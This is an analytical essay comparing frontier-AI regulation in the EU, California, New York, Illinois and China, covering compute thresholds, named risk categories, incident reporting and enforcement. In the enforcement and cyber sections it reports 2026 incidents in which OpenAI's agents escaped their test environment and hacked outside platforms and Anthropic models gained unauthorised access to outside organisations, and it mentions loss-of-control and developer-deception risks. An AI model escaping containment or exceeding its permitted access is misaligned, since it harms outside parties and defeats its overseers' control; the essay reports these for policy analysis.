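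A rule on retesting has to list the changes that require a new test. Further training clearly should be on the list, and so should new tools that let a model act for longer or operate laboratory equipment. A change to the filters affects only the safeguards, so a reviewer could repeat the refusal tests and keep the capability result. This is why one set of capability tests can serve for both Fable and Mythos. Automated tests are quick enough to repeat after every significant change, but an eight-week laboratory trial is not, so the rule must also set how far a model may change before an old trial stops counting as evidence about it.

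## The European Union's four named risks and its procedure for adding more

The EU AI Act sets which models come under review and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Every developer that signs the Code must assess the same four risks, but decides for itself how much of each is acceptable. The Act contains no passing score for any safety test. A developer can release a model without waiting for an answer from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission can investigate, fine the company or restrict the model afterwards.

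### How a model comes under the rules

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have two levels. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its developer has mainly documentation and copyright duties. Only developers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the models' dangers and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

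Article 51 of the Act places a model in that second group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Training compute is evidence of capability rather than the legal test, so the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

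Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their chips and data in advance, so the two weeks can start before training does. With the notification, the developer may argue, and must prove, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do, so a promise of good filters would presumably not be enough. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the US executive order has the same gap.

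For models below the line, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
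- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex gives these criteria no weights and no minimum score, so a developer can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model, even if it knows how many business customers it has. The last two criteria have little to do with dangerous abilities. A mediocre model could qualify because so many people depend on it that its errors would spread widely.

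A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose objections the Commission rejected, though either developer could challenge the decision in the EU courts.

### Training compute as a trigger

Compute is known before training, officials can check it against records of chips and running time, and it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to draw out the model's abilities. None of the capability tests used for biology or cyber has all three advantages.

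Whether compute still measures the right thing is less certain. Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Better training methods weaken the prediction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After t years, a developer could reach the ability that once took 10^25 FLOP with

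C(t) = 10^25 × 2^(−t)

After three years, training an equally capable model would take 1.25 × 10^24 floating-point operations, an eighth of the threshold. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones the legislators had in mind without having to notify anyone.

A fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models, yet it misses some efficient models that should be covered. The Commission can't correct both errors by moving the threshold, because raising it would exempt more of the efficient models and lowering it would impose heavy duties on more ordinary ones.

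The Act leans towards raising the compute threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models. If the best models of 2030 take 10^27 FLOP to train and the Commission raises the threshold to that level, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 might lose its presumption of systemic risk, although the pathogen would be just as deadly. Raising the threshold as models improve makes sense as a way to spare smaller companies, but it makes much less sense for a danger that stays the same, unless defences have improved too.

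The other weakness is later training that uses little compute. The developer's own later training counts towards the total, but the rule is looser for a company that modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 8 × 10^24. A specialist could use 10^23 FLOP, an eightieth of that threshold, to train the model to find software flaws without taking on those duties under this rule. How much ability this would add has to be tested, but OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning can add a lot. Longer "thinking" when the model is in use doesn't count either, because it isn't training.

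Compute is still a reasonable first filter, and the European version is better than a compute threshold alone because the Commission can correct it case by case. However, a developer below the threshold may learn only after release that its model is covered. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the benchmark scores at which it would consider designating a model. Article 51 already lets it add benchmarks, but the text in force in July 2026 included none and kept the original compute threshold of 10^25.

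### The four risks in the Code

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk. An appendix to that chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for every covered model:

- CBRN, which includes accidents as well as attacks;
- loss of control, with deception, self-replication and a model improving other AI models by itself among the possible causes;
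- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, whether of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The EU's definitions of the four risks contain no numbers, whereas US state laws set thresholds for deaths and dollar damage. The CBRN and cyber definitions depend on whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers for an attacker or increases the damage. Automated AI research, which some developers' frameworks treat as a separate domain, appears only as a source of loss of control.

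A common list makes the requirements more predictable. A developer that signs knows from the start of a project which four assessments it must produce, and it can't drop one by changing its own policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025.

### How a fifth risk gets onto the list

Signatories must also look for risks that the Code doesn't name. The developer first lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then examines each harm's characteristics, such as how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, it decides which harms are systemic risks for its model, and those go through the same assessment as the four named risks.

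Suppose a developer notices that many users have become emotionally dependent on its model. That could harm public health, so it belongs on the first list. The developer would then ask whether the harm comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, whether it is large enough to have a significant impact in the EU, and how it spreads. If a much weaker chatbot produces the same dependence, the developer could reasonably conclude that the risk is not systemic in the Act's sense, even if the harm to users is serious.

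A rival with similar users might conclude the opposite, and then only one of the two companies would test for dependence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can narrow such differences because signatories must take into account what it tells them about risks. But the procedure can't add a fifth risk for all signatories, which would take a new version of the Code.

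The Code's open-ended search addresses the objection that a fixed list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. The approach is sensible on paper, but it relies on companies for a task on which their frameworks received some of their lowest scores from Stelling and colleagues. The AI Office can see every signatory's assessments, so it is better placed than any single company to notice a risk that several have missed.

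The standard expected of developers can also change without an amendment. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one laboratory develops a much better test for deception, the others may have to adopt something as good. This keeps the Code current, but a developer can't know at the start of a training run what the best available test will be at the end.

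### Acceptance criteria and reports

Under the Code's fourth commitment, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. For each of the four named risks, they must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one above what the model can currently do. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests.

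CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance, so it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. A signatory should therefore be able to say, before testing starts, what score would put its model over a threshold, which is what Mowshowitz asked about Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's higher weapons threshold.

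Read literally, the Code lets developers use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four it names. Manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI, which has signed the Code, has no tiers for it in its legal framework. The AI Office decides how strictly to enforce the rule, and if it accepts OpenAI's omission, other developers will want to know whether they can omit tiers too.

The Code's two main required documents are a framework, which describes the developer's general method, criteria and safeguards, and a model report, which applies them to one model. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they doubt that it is adequate or that they are following it. The developer sends the AI Office the model report before putting the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for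 a reply. It also updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework might look like for a developer starting from scratch. METR based it mainly on the Code and left placeholders for a company to fill in.

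### What signing changes

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, so a developer that refuses to sign the Code still has it. Signing gives the developer a recognised way to show that it complies. The AI Office can then check whether the developer did what the Code describes, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

A company that does not sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. In practice it would probably have to explain its own method and how that method covers everything the Act requires, including risks for which the Code provides a template. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Non-signers gain some freedom in choosing a method but are less able to predict what the AI Office will accept. The Act does not require them to use the Code's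 list of four risks, but an assessment that ignored cyberattacks would be very hard to defend.

### Who can change which part

| Document | What it settles | Who can change it | Notice before a change applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | The duties, the meaning of systemic risk, the fines | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The length of the legislative process, about eight months for the 2026 amendments |
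| Delegated acts | The 10^25 line, any added benchmarks, the Annex XIII criteria | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Normally three months, or six if either institution asks for more time |
| The Code | The four named risks, the reports, the form of the acceptance criteria | The AI Office organises a revision, and developers choose whether to sign it | None fixed |
| The Commission's guidelines | How to count compute, and who is responsible for a modified model | The Commission alone | None fixed |

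A delegated act lets the Commission change certain details of a law without a full legislative process. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the conditions on this power. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time. A new act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, but the wait is shorter if both say early that they won't object.

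This is the clearest revision rule among the systems examined so far, because it sets out who decides, on what grounds and with how much notice. But the three months' notice may be shorter than a training run, and Article 51 doesn't specify which threshold applies to a model already in training when the threshold changes. The Commission could settle that in the delegated act, and developers would have good reason to ask it to do so.

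The guidelines are much easier to change, and they can matter as much as the threshold. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the current counting rules, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the model is covered. The Commission could stop counting synthetic data without a vote in Parliament or a delegated act, and the same model would then fall below the threshold. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a developer planning a training run will follow them anyway.

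The Code's drafters advised reviewing it on a regular cycle, such as every two years. Developers would then know when to expect new duties, which they can't learn from the Code now. But two years is a long time given the pace of recent cyber results, so the Code would also need a faster procedure for emergencies.

The 2026 amendments left the compute threshold unchanged but changed who supervises the Code. The Commission now judges whether the Code covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and must publish its assessment. The amendments also removed a power in the original Act to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which had been one way to bind companies that hadn't signed. The Commission can still write common rules if the Code proves inadequate.

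### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Developers had owed these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, require access to a model and order measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers when those aren't enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The 2026 amendments added a clause on "adequate resources" for the AI Office.

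The EU had a difficult case to consider as soon as it gained the new powers. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a document headed "Simple request for information", with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. AFP reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, but most of these apparently concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen,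 the commissioner responsible, said the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. These questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

Virkkunen also said that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This is an efficient use of a small staff, but only the companies in those talks learn what the AI Office considers good enough. Companies invited to the private US briefings in August gained a similar advantage.

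The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that it could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), which describes the missing report, mentions no penalty.

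On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. The AI Office had sent them requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August, so these may not have been a second round of requests. A request is only a preliminary step. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond. By early December, the reported enforcement consisted of requests, dialogues and warnings, with no reports of a designation under Annex XIII, a fine or a restriction on a model.

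### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The hacking incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about what the Commission can do then. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market". He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

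Both positions can be partly right, because a developer's duties can begin before all of the Commission's remedies are available. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, but a model can be recalled only once it is on the market. The Commission may therefore be able to punish a developer for failing to assess or report the risk of an internal test, yet have no clear power to stop the test.

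Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that even when the offending model has been released, a company can say it has shut that model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to state which measures they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Publishing such a list would also help developers, who now know the Commission's full range of powers but not what would lead it to move from a dialogue to a restriction.

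### Where the real threshold lies

Two signatories to the Code could have equally capable models but set different thresholds for unacceptable biological risk. One might set the threshold at a model that significantly helps a novice make a known agent, and the other at a model that can replace an expert designing a new one. Both companies could define measurable tiers in advance and send their reports on time. If their models meet the first threshold but not the second, the first company must withhold its model until it has stronger safeguards, while the second may release. Critics of self-chosen criteria conclude that the Code sets no decision threshold and only requires each company to have one.

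However, the AI Office can object that a company's criteria are not appropriate, so the real threshold is whatever the AI Office will accept. A newcomer has no way to look that up, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the compliance dialogues are private.

The usual argument against fixed numbers is that they would soon be wrong, and the speed at which models saturated the cyber tests supports this. A number that is too strict would also keep useful models off the market until someone changed it.

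That is a good argument against putting test scores in a law, but not against a common description of the harm. A description such as "enables a person without specialist training to make a known biological weapon" doesn't go out of date when models improve, even though the tests for it do. The argument also doesn't justify letting each company choose its own level, because all the signatories could share a threshold and revise it together.

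The AI Office receives the frameworks and model reports of every signatory, so it is now well placed to publish, for each of the four named risks, the lowest tier at which it would expect stronger safeguards. It could also commit to a notice period before changing these minimums. Some developers would probably settle at the minimums instead of going beyond them, so the AI Office would have to set them carefully. But companies would be able to check them before starting a training run.

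## State laws in the US that define catastrophe by numbers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same wording. None of the three states approves models before release, so the definition determines only what a developer must assess, publish and report. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks but, unlike these state laws, puts no number on any of them.

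### Who SB 53 covers

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds for coverage. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can check both figures before a training run starts.

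Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, and must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product details, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

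The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this combination of compute and revenue as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. However, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish an assessment of its dangers. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

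### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to harm of that size. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
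- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The comparison in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) shows that California's law does not cover harmful manipulation. A company that has signed the European Code must assess manipulation for the AI Office but not for California.

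The law doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model".

That last exclusion works as a baseline for uplift. A developer can excuse its model for providing information that is in a public textbook, but not on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would provide it too. The definition therefore rules out the "marginal risk" argument, in which a developer points to its competitors' weaker safeguards. A developer can still make that argument in its own framework, which is the document the state enforces.

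### The state sets the harm and the developer sets the threshold

Nobody can directly test whether a model would cause 50 deaths, so a large developer has to choose capabilities that could lead to such a harm, set its own thresholds for them, and describe its method in its framework. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine against a large developer that breaks its own framework. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

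The casualty figure is more useful for keeping ordinary harms, such as a single fraud or a fatal accident, out of the law than for guiding a developer's tests. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Halving it would hardly change the tests, because no laboratory trial can distinguish a model that might contribute to 60 deaths from one that might contribute to 120.

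SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, and another has a 50% chance each year of contributing to an accident that injures 40. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year from the first model and 20 injuries a year from the second. The accident is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however likely it is. The epidemic is one if a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as a "material" risk, and careful developers could disagree about whether it does.

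### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text with that of California's law.

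Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer covered in one state can expect to be covered in the others if it operates there. The laws differ mainly in how the states supervise developers.

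| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
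| Registration by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the developer has only 24 hours to tell the relevant authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

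The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement resembles licensing, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not assess any model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

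Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, though all three legislatures considered them. In response to opponents, California's drafters removed a requirement for audits that would have begun in 2030. New York dropped its requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The audit partly answers a complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate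 as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a company with a very lax biological threshold could get a clean report.

New York is still setting up its AI oversight office. In September, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, the office had opened registration and the state's attorney general had created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). AEI's October survey listed no comparable law in any other state.

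### Many small cyberattacks

Take a model that helps criminals use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Say there were 10,000 successful attacks a year before its release, with an average loss of $500,000, and 14,000 afterwards. The extra attacks cost

4,000 × $500,000 = $2 billion a year

That is twice SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. But if the worst single attack costs $40 million, no incident comes near the threshold, and the model poses no catastrophic risk under the law.

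The model would probably fall outside the definition even if one of those attacks cost $3 billion, because people chose the target and directed the work. The cyber clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. For weapons, however, the law covers a model that helps people. The reason for this difference is unclear, since a skilled criminal with a powerful assistant may be a more likely danger than a model acting alone. Meta's framework is broader here because it has a threshold for models that make devastating attacks much cheaper.

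A harder case is an agent that acts alone. It finds a flaw in a widely used accounting program and, over one weekend, breaks into 2,000 companies that use it. Each company loses $600,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. This is a catastrophe only if the break-ins count as a single incident, because each company's loss is far below the threshold. None of the three laws defines "single incident". The shared flaw and the single attacker suggest one incident, but the developer's lawyers would surely argue for 2,000. They could also argue that sales lost while the systems were down are not "damage to, or loss of, property", which would reduce the total that counts.

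The single-incident rule keeps the law focused on disasters, where it is also easier to establish what the model contributed. Adding up small harms would make the definition too broad. If 100,000 fraudsters each stole an extra $10,000 with the help of better-written emails, the total would reach $1 billion, and almost any popular chatbot might qualify. A legislature could keep this focus on disasters and still count attacks that exploit the same flaw within, say, 30 days as one incident.

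According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, but California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

That result is unsurprising given the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. The first two, loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It is the only category that requires no injury or damage, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars will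 usually fall outside all four categories.

To meet opponents' concerns, legislators limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, now says that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

The harm figures also make the reporting deadlines hard to apply. California gives developers 15 days to report after discovering a critical incident, but a developer that discovers a break-in may not know for months whether the damage exceeded $1 billion. New York and Illinois require a report once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This makes it clearer when the deadline starts, but the developer still has to estimate the total damage.

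### Why the drafters chose this approach

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The expert group he convened produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design the safeguards and disclose what they find, because they know most about their models, and the government checks their claims. In SB 53's findings, the legislature gave a similar reason for relying on industry expertise, but added that companies' voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient. AEI also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

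A definition based on harm, such as fifty deaths, will mean the same thing in 2030, whereas the UK's cyber tests became too easy for new models within months. Legislators in New York and Illinois could also copy California's definition without agreeing on any technical test, and a developer operating in all three states has only one definition to learn.

The wording is therefore stable, but it is less precise than it looks. Hochul wanted more specificity, and the California text gave her an exact figure for harm, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or where one incident ends. This uncertainty is tolerable for developers as long as no official can use the definition to block a release. It matters more for incident reports, because a large developer that guesses wrong can be fined. It would matter most if Congress adopted the definition as a ground for keeping models off the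 market.

### Who can change the criteria

Earlier drafts of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", so nobody has to review that definition's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, or its three routes.

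The California Department of Technology must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These instructions are unusually well suited to producing predictable criteria. The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and fits the law's purposes. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. In August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's California Agency Reports register, still showed no report as filed.

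A recommendation has no effect until the legislature passes a bill. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote or another special route. A change recommended in January 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028 at the earliest. This delay gives developers plenty of notice but prevents the state from responding quickly to a new danger.

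New York can move faster because its office may write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office can't change the casualty and damage figures, which are in the statute, but it could probably issue a rule explaining what counts as a single incident. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would probably need a new law, since the rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not controls on the models.

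The Illinois text that the senate passed grants no such general power. The Illinois agency reports each year from 2029 and can recommend changes, as New York's office must do from 2028.

All three laws also let a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. In California and New York, federal compliance can replace only the state's incident-reporting rules, and New York still requires copies of the reports. In Illinois it can replace the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would be a poor candidate for designation because it sets up voluntary testing rather than incident reporting.

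### California's first year and the next bills

In November 2026 Singer, Bateman and colleagues published *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They observe that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining access to outside databases. They support the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, because acting too early could entrench bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed.

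Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They consider several basic questions still open, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The Hugging Face case supports their point about incidents, because a law meant to gather evidence did not require a report of one of the most informative events of its first year.

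One of the writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI. These ties make the advice well informed but not entirely detached. The Office of Emergency Services must publish the state's own evidence, its first anonymised summary of incidents, by January 2027.

According to Moses, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

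Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". He describes SB 27 as far more aggressive because it would limit the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to station independent auditors at the leading developers. Under SB 27, the government would decide how the limits change, so developers would need to know much more about how officials make decisions than they do under SB 53.

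## China's registration of generative AI services against a published test standard

A company in China can't offer a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted its registration, whereas a developer in California can release a model as soon as it has published the required reports. The pass marks for China's test are public, unlike those of the US cyber benchmark, but the test measures the content of a model's answers rather than how dangerous its abilities are.

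### Who registers and who decides

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, says the phrase covers nearly every text or image generator that the public can use. Coverage therefore depends on a service's audience rather than on training compute, so a small model behind a popular app needs registration, while a far more capable one that a company uses only internally does not. The rule is unclear for products sold to businesses, and officials may include some of them.

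China has two registrations. The older one, introduced in 2022 for algorithms, is largely a formality. It was designed for recommendation systems, whose providers could file up to ten working days after launch. For public generative AI, regulators added a much harder registration that the Interim Measures don't describe. One lawyer said that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

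For this second registration, the company submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts so they can try the model before launch. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to the central CAC.

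Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang described companies as merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan, because officials test models before launch and can keep them offline. By August 2024, 190 models had registered. The government publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and reapply. But a company that never receives a refusal may have no decision to contest.

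These interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers described a process that kept changing, so some details have probably changed since.

### The 31 listed risks

TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, first published the test standard in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as the document is titled, required companies to submit an assessment report when they registered. If a company did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

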